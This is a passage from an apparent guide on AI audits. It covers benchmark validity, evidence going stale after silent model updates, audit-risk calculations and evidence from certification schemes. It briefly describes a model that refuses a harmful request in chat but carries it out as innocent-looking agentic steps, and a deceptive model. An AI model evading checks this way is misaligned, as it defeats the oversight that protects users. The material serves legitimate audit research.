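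Strict wording also has drawbacks, because people may ignore a standard that doesn't fit their work and auditors sometimes need room for judgement. New York's hiring law specifies its main calculation in detail, but employers could still decide for themselves that the law did not cover them. Detail is most useful where a laboratory could otherwise skip a step that the rest of the standard relies on.

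### One clause rewritten

Under clause 4.1.5, internal validation studies "shall also consider the effect of overestimating and underestimating the number of contributors". A stronger version could read:

> Before testing, the laboratory shall list the types of sample it intends to analyse in casework, by number of contributors, mixture ratio, amount of DNA, degradation and relatedness. For each type, it shall state the highest false positive and false negative rates it will accept. The laboratory's own analysts shall estimate the number of contributors in every test sample without knowing the true number. The laboratory shall report both error rates for each type of sample, based on those estimates. It shall not use the software in casework on any type of sample unless it has shown, with 95% confidence, that both error rates for that type are below its stated limits.

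This version names who does the work, joins the error rates to the analysts' estimates and turns "limitations" into a ban on particular uses. It contains no minimum number of samples, because the number follows from the laboratory's own limit. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, a laboratory needs about 300 tests without an error. A limit of 10% needs only 29. Two error-free tests would rule out nothing below 78%. (Comparisons that use the same mixture are not fully independent, so the real numbers would be somewhat higher.)

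The laboratory in the board's example could still stop after testing a few four-person mixtures, but it couldn't then use the software on such mixtures in casework.

The new clause needs to be checked for loopholes as critically as the old one. A laboratory could comply while accepting a false negative rate of 50%, for instance, although a judge could see the figure and ask about it. A laboratory could also define one very broad type, "mixtures of two to five people", and let good results on easy samples hide bad results on hard ones. The clause should therefore require a separate type for each number of contributors. It would help to show the draft to defence lawyers, who would probably find more loopholes.

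The board could make such changes in the revision of ASB 018 that NIST's *OSAC Standards Bulletin* (2025) lists among its new projects, with a notice dated September 12, 2025. The proposed scope also covers how laboratories develop and verify their protocols for casework, so the new edition could require laboratories to state in those protocols which samples the software must not analyse.

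## Check that the evidence measures the harm and is still current

A criterion can name the right harm, leave no loophole in its wording and still produce misleading evidence. The housing association's software must mark every report of a gas smell or a broken boiler as urgent. A program that marked every request as urgent would pass, but gas leaks would then wait in the same queue as dripping taps. The urgent mark is only a proxy for how soon someone makes the flat safe, which is what matters to the tenant. Evidence can also mislead if it describes a system no longer in use, or only part of the current one.

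### The health-care algorithm

The algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care is the best-documented case of a stand-in measure. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the patients' later medical records, a level of access that auditors rarely get. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3% for extra care.

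The researchers compared the algorithm's cost predictions with what patients later cost and with how ill they were.

| Measure | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic illnesses at the cut-off for automatic selection | 4.8 | 3.8 |

An audit of predictive accuracy would have passed the algorithm because, as the first two rows show, patients with the same score went on to cost about the same whatever their race. Banning race as an input would not have helped either, since the algorithm already excluded it. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

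The bias appears only in the last row. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year on average than White patients, probably because they faced more barriers to care and had less reason to trust it. A more accurate prediction of cost would have reproduced that difference more closely.

The estimated rise in the Black share of selected patients, from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation. The researchers already knew how ill each patient was, which no working algorithm does, and replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. When the researchers trained their own algorithms, the top group was 14.1% Black if the algorithm predicted total cost and 26.7% if it predicted chronic illnesses. Changing the target nearly doubled the Black share, though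 the rise was smaller than in the simulation.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Changing the prediction target to a mixture of health and cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Cost was an understandable choice because the programme was partly meant to save money, cost data were easy to get, and sicker patients do generally cost more. Ragnedda and Ruiu want audits to name such proxies and explain why they represent the underlying goal. That would have drawn attention to the choice, but the manufacturer could have written a persuasive explanation. A criterion would be harder to satisfy if it also required a second measure closer to the harm, and a comparison, using that measure, of people with the same score. For the housing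 association, the second measure could be the time between a gas report and an engineer's arrival.

### Construct validity in AI benchmarks

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures what its users say it measures. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. AI auditors can't observe "safety" directly either, and often rely on *benchmarks*, which are sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers.

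Many benchmarks come with little evidence that they measure the right thing. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Most papers defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, such as those of "harmlessness".

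Safety benchmarks have further problems. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of them and found that 81% tested only known risks that the designers had defined in advance. Only 36 distinguished harms by severity, and only 14 of those justified the distinction properly. Yu and colleagues also point out that halving a model's toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm.

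A benchmark's scorer can matter more than its prompts. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) split each of five safety benchmarks into its prompts and its scorer, an AI model with instructions for judging whether an answer is unsafe. They then tested 13 open models with every combination of prompts and scorer. The table shows the results for answers to the prompts from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions.

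| Scorer | What it looks for | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Any kind of answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | A specific and convincing answer | 45% |
| HarmEval | An ethical concern | 35% |
| HEx-PHI | Help that violates a usage policy | 29% |
| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | 12% |

If a criterion required an unsafe rate below 20% on "a recognised benchmark", the same answers would fail with four of these scorers and pass with the fifth. A criterion should therefore name the scorer and its settings as well as the benchmark.

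Agreement between benchmarks also depended on the type of harm. Their rankings of the 13 models had an average correlation of 0.84 for fraud, but only 0.39 for hate, harassment and violence and 0.29 for privacy. This part of the study was exploratory, and benchmarks may use the same label for somewhat different harms. Still, an auditor who reports a good privacy result from one benchmark has little reason to expect the same from another.

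A single score can also combine separate abilities. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined HELM Safety, a public suite of tests. Four of its datasets seem to measure how reliably a model refuses harmful requests. Three had become so easy that they no longer separated the models, with average pass rates of 92% to 94%. For the fourth, HarmBench, the researchers analysed 398 items and 81 models.

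One general tendency to refuse does not seem to explain the results. The researchers' statistical model predicted each AI model's answers better when it used separate refusal scores for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Their measure of prediction error fell from 0.322 for the best version with a single refusal score to 0.258.

Of the 398 items, 100 concern copyright and 56 concern chemical or biological harm. A model that helped with every chemical or biological request and refused everything else would pass 86% of the items. Someone worried about weapons should ask for the audit's result on those 56 items.

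Running a dummy system, such as the program that calls every repair urgent, is an easy way to find a bad test. If the dummy does well, a good score on the test is weak evidence of good judgement. R-Judge is a benchmark in which models judge whether records of AI agents' actions are safe. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports that a dummy that always answered "unsafe" beat five of the systems tested.

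### Five errors in an audit of benchmarks

Researchers can check a benchmark by editing its questions. A change of format should leave the score alone, while a change of meaning should usually move it. But these checks can go wrong too. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, tried the method on two small open models and five safety benchmarks, and recorded the errors they made:

| Error | What happened |
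|---|---|
| The edit had no effect on the test | On two benchmarks, a change to the answer labels never reached the questions that the scorer used. |
| The software could not read the answers | It recognised 44% of one model's answers on a benchmark and marked the other 56% as wrong. |
| The scorer broke the benchmark's own rules | A score of 0.99 looked like excellent fairness, but meant that the model almost always preferred the stereotype. |
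| The error bars ignored the pairing of original and edited questions | An estimate of about 9.5 had a confidence interval 26.4 wide. |
| The measure did not suit the benchmark | One model's answers stayed the same when the researchers swapped demographic groups. This could mean that the model was fair or that the benchmark did not work. |

The evidence for the fourth error is the weakest, because it comes from a model outside the main sample and has no controlled before-and-after comparison. The study is also small, with 200 questions from each benchmark and ten combinations of model and benchmark. None of the ten could have reached the highest grade, because the researchers had not finished two of the six checks for it. The study shows that such errors happen in practice, but it doesn't measure how common they are.

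The researchers introduced another scoring bug while fixing the first error, and noticed it only when they looked at the scorer's raw output. They mainly recommend that auditors publish a log of the errors they found, including how much each one changed the result, because a reader who sees only the final number cannot tell whether the test worked properly.

### Tests of the wrong part of a company

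A valid test can still support the wrong conclusion if the auditor runs it on something unrepresentative. Brundage and colleagues describe four such mistakes in audits of leading AI developers, which they call abstraction errors:

- *Portfolio blindness* means auditing the most visible or best-behaved product. A company's public chatbot may be well controlled while its staff use an internal version with much broader permissions.
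- *Configuration drift* means that the settings around a model change after the audit. The company might relax a content filter, add a web search tool or send some users to another model at busy times, all without touching the model that the auditor tested.
- *Non-compositional safety* means that safe parts can form an unsafe whole. A model may refuse a harmful request in an ordinary chat but carry it out as a series of innocent-looking steps when it works as an agent with access to several tools.
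- *Boundary mismatch* means that a company protects its product well and its internal systems badly. Passwords and usage limits on the public service do nothing to stop a thief who copies the model from a research server and runs it without any filters.

According to the paper, at least two leading AI companies have had research-related intellectual property stolen, so the last error is more than theoretical. The argument for the other three is based mainly on how these companies work, not on a count of misleading audits.

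Testing parts in isolation can also make a system look more dangerous than it is. A model that tends to deceive users may pose little risk inside a product with strong controls. An auditor therefore needs to test the whole product under realistic conditions, whether its parts passed or failed their own tests.

Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should treat the company as the main unit of analysis and look at its computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models. This requires much more access, and they acknowledge that their two highest levels of assurance are not yet feasible. An easier, partial remedy is to make the company list every version of its models in use, inside and outside the company, and have the report state which ones the auditor tested.

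### How evidence goes stale

Even representative evidence goes stale when the system changes. Brundage and colleagues warn that this can happen within days or weeks.

Suppose each update has a 2% chance of breaking something the auditor tested. After a year of monthly updates, the chance that at least one has done so is 1 − 0.98¹², or 22%. With weekly updates, it is 65%. A fixed schedule of quarterly retests, such as the one under AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, would leave three updates between tests for a system updated monthly and 13 for one updated weekly.

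Outsiders often cannot tell whether a model has changed. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine gave their models dated or numbered names, but only two published a central list showing which version each general name currently referred to. DeepSeek, for example, kept the name "deepseek-chat" while replacing the model behind it several times. None of the nine published enough for an outsider to verify that the model in use was the one described in the safety documents.

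One researcher scored the companies from public information and a second checked the evidence. An auditor with inside access could find out more, so the result mainly concerns customers, regulators and others who read a report later. Version names would not fully solve the problem for these readers, because a company can change filters and instructions without changing the version.

Tests also become outdated. The three HELM Safety datasets that nearly every model now passes may still expose a weak model, but they do little to distinguish between strong ones. Khan and Hadfield-Menell recommend regularly checking AI scorers on current models' answers, because a scorer that once separated safe from unsafe answers may no longer do so.

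### Expiry dates and review schedules

Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the system. They also want it to define a *material change*, a change large enough to require a new evaluation. The certificate should lapse after a set period, or lose its status automatically when such a change occurs.

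They also propose reviewing each part of a company as often as it changes:

| What changes | Review |
|---|---|
| Governance, safety culture, security practices | In depth, once or twice a year |
| Training runs, new releases, serious incidents | After each event |
| Model behaviour, settings, patterns of use | Continuous automatic monitoring |

Repeating the whole audit after every change would be wasteful. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a register that lists each piece of evidence with its configuration, its expiry date and what it depends on. A change then cancels only the evidence that depends on what changed. If the housing association's supplier updates the software, the test of 300 requests expires but the minutes of the monthly reviews remain valid. If the named manager leaves, the association has to check the reviews again but can keep the test.

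As Srivastava acknowledges, nobody has yet shown that this register improves decisions. Its main weakness is that someone has to list the dependencies correctly in advance. This is hardest when parts that are safe on their own can be unsafe together, because a small change to one tool may affect evidence that seemed unrelated. A sensible precaution would be to rerun a few tests from every criterion after each update, even those the update should not affect. The association should also keep the dated register, which would help to prove after a failure that evidence was stale.

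### What counts as a material change

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that there was no consensus on what should trigger a new certification, such as how much a model's abilities had to change. The question was still open in August, when Abraham and Bucknall wrote that most governance frameworks did not clearly specify when a change requires disclosure or a new evaluation. Several legal definitions and proposals exist, but they use different tests.

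The EU's AI Act classes some systems, such as those used in hiring, as high-risk. Before such a system goes on the market, its provider must check it against the Act's requirements in a *conformity assessment*. A later "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) describes this as a change that was not foreseen or planned for in the first assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. *Update Opacity* (2026) gives the example of a tool that moves from supporting decisions to making them automatically.

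This definition is useful for a change of purpose, but it sets no numerical threshold for a gradual change in performance. It also gives providers a reason to describe many future changes in the first assessment. If a provider describes planned retraining very broadly, later versions could differ a lot from the one that passed. US medical device rules offer a stricter example. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) explains that the Food and Drug Administration can approve a plan for future changes together with a device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, but only if it follows the agreed procedure and the new version meets acceptance criteria set in advance.

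For AI that government agencies use, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes a measurable trigger that treats a change as material if it moves outcomes by more than a threshold the agency set beforehand. Another criterion is whether the update alters the factors that drive the system's decisions. The paper rejects a full review of every minor adjustment, which would freeze the use of AI. Abraham and Bucknall combine three triggers, based on new capabilities, drift in behaviour and changes to components. Combining them makes sense because a behaviour test can catch unannounced changes, and a component trigger can catch changes that the test doesn't measure.

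Criteria can change too, which matters when an auditor judges a company against its own safety policy. *Silent Revision* (2026) counts a policy change as material if it alters the scope, the threshold, who must act, the strength of the obligation, what the company discloses or the consequences. Replacing "will" with "aim to" is therefore material, but moving a paragraph is not. An auditor could use this test to decide whether last year's pass still applies to the current policy.

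Setting a numerical threshold always means trading missed problems against false alarms. Suppose the housing association's software misfiled 1% of gas reports when it was audited. After each update, the association tests the software on 300 newly written gas reports and orders a full retest if the number of errors reaches a limit.

| Errors that trigger a retest | Chance of a needless retest if the rate is still 1% | Chance of catching a rise to 3% |
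|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 18% | 95% |
| 7 or more | 3% | 80% |

The association pays for the needless retests, so it may prefer a limit of seven. The tenants bear the risk of a missed rise and have good reason to prefer five. The association should write down the agreed limit before the next update, so that it cannot choose a more convenient one after seeing the errors.

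## Work out how much a pass should reassure you

Financial auditors have a model for the chance that a clean opinion is wrong. It is a useful starting point for AI audits, but it covers only errors that the criteria define as errors.

### The audit risk model

*Audit risk* is the risk of wrongly passing accounts that contain a material misstatement. In the US, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of public companies. PCAOB's *AS 1101* splits audit risk into three parts, which also fit the housing association's repair-sorting software:

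- *Inherent risk* is the chance that an error arises before anyone tries to control it, as when the software misfiles gas reports.
- *Control risk* is the chance that the organisation's own checks fail to prevent or catch the error in time, as when the manager's monthly review overlooks it.
- *Detection risk* is the chance that the auditor's tests miss it as well.

The PCAOB calls audit risk a "function" of these parts without giving a formula, but auditors often multiply them. If inherent risk is 40% and control risk is 50%, there is a 20% chance that an error remains when the auditor starts testing. The auditor can't change that figure but can change the amount of testing. To bring audit risk down to 5%, the tests must miss no more than a quarter of the errors. If the manager's reviews were useless, the tests could miss no more than an eighth.

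The 5% is the chance that an error exists and the auditor misses it. The chance that a given pass is wrong is slightly higher, because a pass rules out the cases where the auditor found the error. Out of 100 such audits, 15 find an error and 85 end in a pass. Five of those 85 passes are wrong, which is about 6%.

A bigger problem is that all three risks cover only errors within the criteria, so mould doesn't raise any of them. Reading the 5% as the chance of harm is an example of the expectation gap.

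### A calculation with four numbers

To include harms outside the criteria, the calculation needs four numbers:

- *p* is the chance, before the audit, that the system has a serious problem.
- *c* is the chance that the criteria require a test for that problem. This is the audit's coverage.
- *d* is the chance that the auditor detects a problem that the criteria require a test for.
- *v* is the chance that the evidence is still current.

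An audit exposes a problem only if the criteria cover it, the auditor detects it and the evidence is current. If these are independent, the chance of all three is *cdv*, so a system with a serious problem passes with probability 1 − *cdv*. If there are also no false alarms, every sound system passes. The chance of a serious problem after a pass is then:

*p*(1 − *cdv*) / (1 − *pcdv*)

The numerator is the chance that a system has a problem and passes, and the denominator is the chance that a system passes, whether or not it has a problem.

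The illustrative values here are *p* = 0.30, *c* = 0.6, *d* = 0.8 and *v* = 0.9. Out of 1,000 systems, 300 have a serious problem. The criteria cover 180 of these, the auditor detects 144, and the evidence is current for about 130. Those 130 systems fail. The other 870 pass, and 170 of them (about 20%) have a serious problem.

So the pass has reduced the risk from 30% to 20%. A reader who assumes the criteria cover everything would set *c* to 1 and believe the risk is 11%.

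| Change to the example | Chance of a serious problem after a pass |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| The evidence is always current | 18% |
| The auditor detects everything the criteria cover | 16% |
| Both of these | 15% |
| The criteria cover 90% of serious problems | 13% |

In this example, the risk cannot fall below 15% unless the criteria change, however careful the auditor is. The formula multiplies coverage by two other factors, and coverage has the most room for improvement here only because it is the lowest of the three. If the criteria covered 90% of serious problems and the auditor detected only half of those, better testing would help more.

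The formula is easier to use with odds. A pass multiplies the odds of a serious problem by 1 − *cdv*, or 0.57 in the example, whatever the reader believed beforehand. A reader who thought the probability of one was 10% should lower it to 6%, and a reader who thought it was 50% should lower it to 36%. These two readers may disagree about whether to use the system even if they agree about the audit.

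### Estimating the four numbers

Earlier audits of similar systems can help you estimate *p*. For instance, 53% of the published bias audits in New York contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8, though an employer would have to decide whether such a ratio is a serious problem.

The coverage table supplies *c*, but the figure needs adjusting because coverage weights harms by severity and this formula treats all serious problems alike. If a rare gas explosion makes up most of the exposure, criteria that test only for gas leaks could have high coverage and still miss most of the serious problems. It is safer to run the calculation separately for each harm, or at least to work out *c* from likelihoods alone.

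A second check of the same material can give a rough value for *d*. New York's city department, for example, found one problem in the bias audits where the State Comptroller found at least 17 potential ones. If all 17 were real, the department's detection rate was at most about 6%. (That is a rate for the regulator's checks, not for the auditors' work.)

For *v*, the rate of change matters most. In the earlier example of monthly updates, *v* falls to 78% after a year.

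Most of these estimates will be ranges. In the coverage table for the hiring law, the invented range was 45% to 60%. With the other values unchanged, the risk after a pass would be between 20% and 22%. Moving the prior, *p*, from 10% to 50% changes that risk far more, so a reader with little time is better off spending it on that estimate.

### When the formula is too optimistic

False alarms have little effect on the risk after a pass. If auditors wrongly failed 10% of sound systems, that risk would rise only from 20% to 21%.

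The independence assumption is more dangerous. The formula needs values of *c*, *d* and *v* for the systems that have problems, which may be worse than the averages for all systems. Evidence might be current for 90% of all systems but for only half of the faulty ones, because the software that changes most often also breaks most often. The risk after a pass would then be 25%.

Companies can also choose easy audits. Suppose a company quietly hires three auditors and publishes only the best result. If each auditor independently has an 80% chance of detecting a covered problem, the chance that all three detect it is only 51%, and the risk after a published pass rises to 24%. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms that stop AI developers from shopping for a favourable auditor. A company could get a similar benefit from a single auditor by leaving its worst product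 out of the scope, which lowers *c*.

The companies that apply may also be more likely to have serious problems than the rest. If 45% of applicants have a serious problem, 32% of those that pass have one. That is higher than the 30% rate among all companies, even though the auditor caught many of the applicants with problems. Certified companies can therefore be more dangerous than uncertified ones without anyone faking a result.

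### Privacy seals on websites

Studies of what happened after certification can test whether a pass predicts less harm. A customer choosing between suppliers needs to know only that. A government deciding whether to make certificates compulsory also needs to know whether certification itself reduces harm, which is much harder to establish.

TRUSTe, a US organisation, sold seals that websites could display, showing that they met its privacy rules. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared popular websites with and without the seal, using safety ratings from a company called SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor's software gave each site a unique email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed the site's downloads on a separate virtual computer to look for spyware.

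| | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without it | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |

A certificate should reassure you only if trustworthy sites have it more often than untrustworthy ones do. Here, 0.17% of trustworthy sites and 0.38% of untrustworthy sites had the seal, so a visitor who saw it should have become more suspicious.

Complex sites might be more likely both to fail automatic tests and to buy seals. Edelman checked this by comparing only sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms, and those with the seal were still more likely to be untrustworthy. The same was true after he adjusted for traffic and type of domain. The size of the effect is less certain. Among all 1,554 TRUSTe members in January 2006, including less popular sites, 3.4% were untrustworthy.

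TRUSTe had few rules about the harms that SiteAdvisor measured. Its criteria did not restrict adware or the number of emails a site could send, so the study partly tests whether the criteria covered those harms. Edelman considers SiteAdvisor's ratings a good proxy for what users care about, but discloses that he sits on the company's advisory board.

TRUSTe (2006) replied that 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both statements could be true without contradicting Edelman's results, because a process can turn some applicants away and still attract a bad group. TRUSTe's handling of complaints is harder to defend. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and, by Edelman's account, decided that none required a member to change anything.

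A competing seal from BBBOnLine had stricter entry requirements, and only three of its 287 sites (1.0%) were untrustworthy. With so few bad sites, the difference could easily be chance. The estimate turned negative, though not significantly, when Edelman looked only at the more complex sites. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applicants and later closed its privacy programme to new ones, so even if its strictness worked, it did not work on a large scale.

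### Hospital accreditation

US hospitals that want payments from Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people, can either pay a private organisation to accredit them or have a state agency inspect them. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) used 4.2 million admissions of Medicare patients to compare 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that chose state inspection.

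| Outcome, after adjustment | Accredited | State-inspected |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, 15 medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, six types of surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' overall rating of their experience, out of 5 | 3.2 | 3.4 |

The researchers concluded that accreditation "is not associated with lower mortality", which is a stronger claim than their data support. The gap in medical deaths had a 95% confidence interval of 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points, and missed significance only because they used a strict threshold to account for testing several outcomes. Four fewer deaths per 1,000 patients would matter a great deal if accreditation were the cause.

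That is doubtful, because the two groups of hospitals were so different. Most of the state-inspected hospitals were rural, and about 93% had fewer than 100 beds, compared with 36% of the accredited ones. The researchers adjusted for size, location, teaching status and patients' illnesses, but billing records contain little clinical detail. Any remaining bias could run either way. The researchers expected it to favour the accredited hospitals, since richer hospitals are more likely to seek accreditation. The Joint Commission, the largest accreditor, argued the opposite, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Joint Commission responds to study*.

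Both groups had inspections, so the comparison also can't show how much inspection itself helps. It tests only whether a private certificate adds anything to a government one.

In *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus*, a column for surgeons, Pellegrini (2019) argued that studies should measure the outcomes accreditation is designed to improve. That is fair to accreditors, whose inspections focus largely on staffing, facilities and procedures. But a patient choosing a hospital wants to know about survival, and needs to know if accreditation was not designed to improve it.

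Other research is more favourable. A 2021 review, *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, looked at 24 studies of patient outcomes. Fifteen reported a benefit, five reported none, and no study found harm overall. However, this count gives weak studies as much weight as strong ones. The studies that linked accreditation to lower mortality also came from only two schemes, one American and one Danish.

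The choice of accreditor seems to matter little. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* (2026) compared two US accreditors on 24 outcomes and found a significant difference in one, heart failure deaths. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about one such difference.

An inspection may also change what it measures. *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) studied 1,984 hospitals in the three weeks before and after surprise inspections. Mortality fell in the week of the inspection and then returned to its usual level. The inspectors therefore collected their evidence in the week when it was least representative, so *v* can be low even when nothing about the hospital has permanently changed.

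### Insurance claims under Cyber Essentials

Cyber Essentials is a British government scheme that certifies organisations that have five basic kinds of protection against common internet attacks. At the lower level, the organisation assesses itself and a certification body verifies its answers. The higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds independent technical tests.

The most striking result comes from insurance. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), which the government commissioned, repeats a National Cyber Security Centre finding that certified organisations made 80% fewer claims in 2022 than others with the same policy. In the UK government speech *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a minister put the difference at 92%. Neither document gives the number of claims or organisations behind its percentage, so readers can't calculate the uncertainty or explain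 why the figures differ.

Comparing holders of the same policy removes differences in what the insurance covers, but not differences between the organisations. Fewer than 1% of eligible organisations held a certificate, according to The Record, so those that did are an unusual group. Pye Tait Consulting found that certified organisations thought they would very likely have introduced the protections anyway, and suggested that they may already have been inclined towards good security.

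Selection probably explains some of the 80% gap but not all of it. Suppose the certificate has no effect, careful organisations make claims at a rate of 0.5% a year, and careless ones at 5%. If 90% of certified organisations are careful but only 5% of the others are, the certified group will make 80% fewer claims. This requires a tenfold difference in claim rates and an almost perfect sorting of careful organisations from careless ones. A 2015 laboratory evaluation also supports a real effect, as it found that the protections mitigated 99% of the internet-based vulnerabilities it examined.

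Selection hardly matters to an insurer setting a premium, because a certificate that only identifies careful customers still justifies a discount. But a government that forced careless organisations to get certified should expect less than an 80% reduction. Even the insurer should be cautious about large losses, because the insurance that comes with the scheme covers only £25,000 and is limited to organisations with a turnover below £20 million.

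The contrast with TRUSTe fits the calculation. Installing security updates and controlling who can log in block many of the attacks that lead to claims, so coverage of this narrow harm is high. TRUSTe's rules barely covered the spam and spyware that SiteAdvisor measured.

### Audits under the EU Digital Services Act

The closest thing to a large-scale record of AI audits comes from the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms and the algorithms that recommend content on them. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) explains that the auditor gives an opinion of positive, positive with comments or negative on each duty, and must recommend improvements with either of the last two.

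The European Commission, which enforces the Act on these companies, investigates whether they comply with some of the duties that auditors check. If auditors had passed platforms that the Commission later found in breach, comparing the two sets of findings would give an estimate of how much auditors miss.

The most important duties here are in Articles 34 and 35, which require platforms to assess and reduce risks such as those to public health and fundamental rights. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed the first 19 reports. Most opinions on these articles were positive, with or without comments. The auditors had mainly checked whether the platforms had documented a process, so even a correct positive opinion is little evidence that the risks fell.

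Auditors gave no opinion on these duties for four platforms that the Commission was already investigating. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG had advised its members to withhold an opinion in many such cases, because the Commission might have evidence the auditor had not seen. Albert suspects the auditors also feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them.

X, formerly Twitter, was the exception. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, gave negative opinions on parts of both articles despite an open investigation. X declined to carry out the recommendations and hired another firm, BDO, for the second round. BDO followed the industry advice and gave no opinion on the duties under investigation.

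| Platform | Auditors' opinions on the risk duties | The Commission's action |
|---|---|---|
| AliExpress | None in the first round | €550 million fine in July 2026 over counterfeit, unsafe and illegal products |
| Temu | No published report by December 2025 | €200 million fine over illegal products |
| Facebook and Instagram | None in the first round | Preliminary finding that Meta failed to protect users from scam advertisements |
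| X | Some negative in the first round, none on investigated duties in the second | Investigation of these duties still open in December 2025 |

The AliExpress fine appears to concern the kind of risk that the platform's first auditor declined to judge. Stan (2026), in *AliExpress fine*, describes it as the largest under the Act so far. Temu's case has no audit opinion to compare it with. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act* concerns Temu's duty to reduce the risk of illegal products. Temu has since promised a risk analysis tailored to its platform and "reliable metrics" for whether its measures work, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026). The finding against Meta, in the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services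 Act*, is not final. X was fined €120 million in December 2025, but for breaching transparency duties, so the fine isn't evidence for or against FTI's opinions on risk.

None of these cases pairs a clean opinion with a final decision on the same duty, so they can't supply a value for *d*. The data are also not missing at random, because the auditors gave no opinion on the duties that the Commission was investigating, and those are the duties where someone could later have checked their judgement.

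Withheld opinions can make the published results look better. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found that positive opinions on individual duties rose from 72% to 79% in a year, while negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. The shares for positive, positive with comments and negative add up to 100%, so they must exclude withheld opinions. If a platform gets a negative opinion one year and a withheld one the next, the overall results therefore improve even if it has fixed nothing. The platforms may also have improved, and four of them were new to the second round. KPMG also audits platforms under the Act.

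Looking only at the overall opinions gives the opposite impression, because 19 of the 23 platforms and search engines in the second round received a negative one. X received a negative overall opinion because of the investigations, although BDO's individual opinions were all positive or positive with comments.

### Outcome data for AI audits

No published study appears to have compared later harm from AI systems that passed an audit with harm from similar systems that did not. New York's bias audits are the largest public collection for hiring tools, but they contain only selection rates and don't record what happened to the applicants. Public assessments of audit quality would start to fill this gap, and Brundage and colleagues recommend that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for them.

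Such a study would need a register of every audit, including those that companies failed or abandoned, so that companies could not hide bad results. It would also need a measure of harm from outside the criteria, as Edelman had, and a comparison group of companies that had not chosen to avoid the audit. If a regulator had to introduce audits gradually, it could draw lots to decide which companies went first.

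The study would need about 290 audited systems and 290 unaudited ones to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 30% to 20% in the share with serious problems. That may be possible for hiring software, but only a handful of companies develop the most capable AI models. For those companies, researchers could instead plant known faults in a test system and count how many the auditors find. This would measure *d* within months, but researchers would still have to estimate *c* by comparing the criteria with a list of harms.

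## Diagnose a failure that follows a clean audit

When a system hurts someone after passing an audit, the auditor is often not at fault, though people tend to blame them. In the invented example of 1,000 systems, about 170 passed with a serious problem. The criteria left out the problem in 120 of them, so a more careful auditor would not have helped. The auditor overlooked it in 36, and the evidence was out of date in the other 14. Porter's surveys separated poor standards from poor performance by asking people for their opinions, but after a real failure, an investigator can use records.

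### Six questions and the records they need

The investigator should begin with one sentence that describes the fault, not the harm. "A child became ill" could have dozens of causes, but a second person can test a statement like "the software filed the mould report of March 3 as routine." The investigator should also copy the logs on the first day, before routine deletion removes them.

| Question | Records | What the answer can point to |
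|---|---|---|
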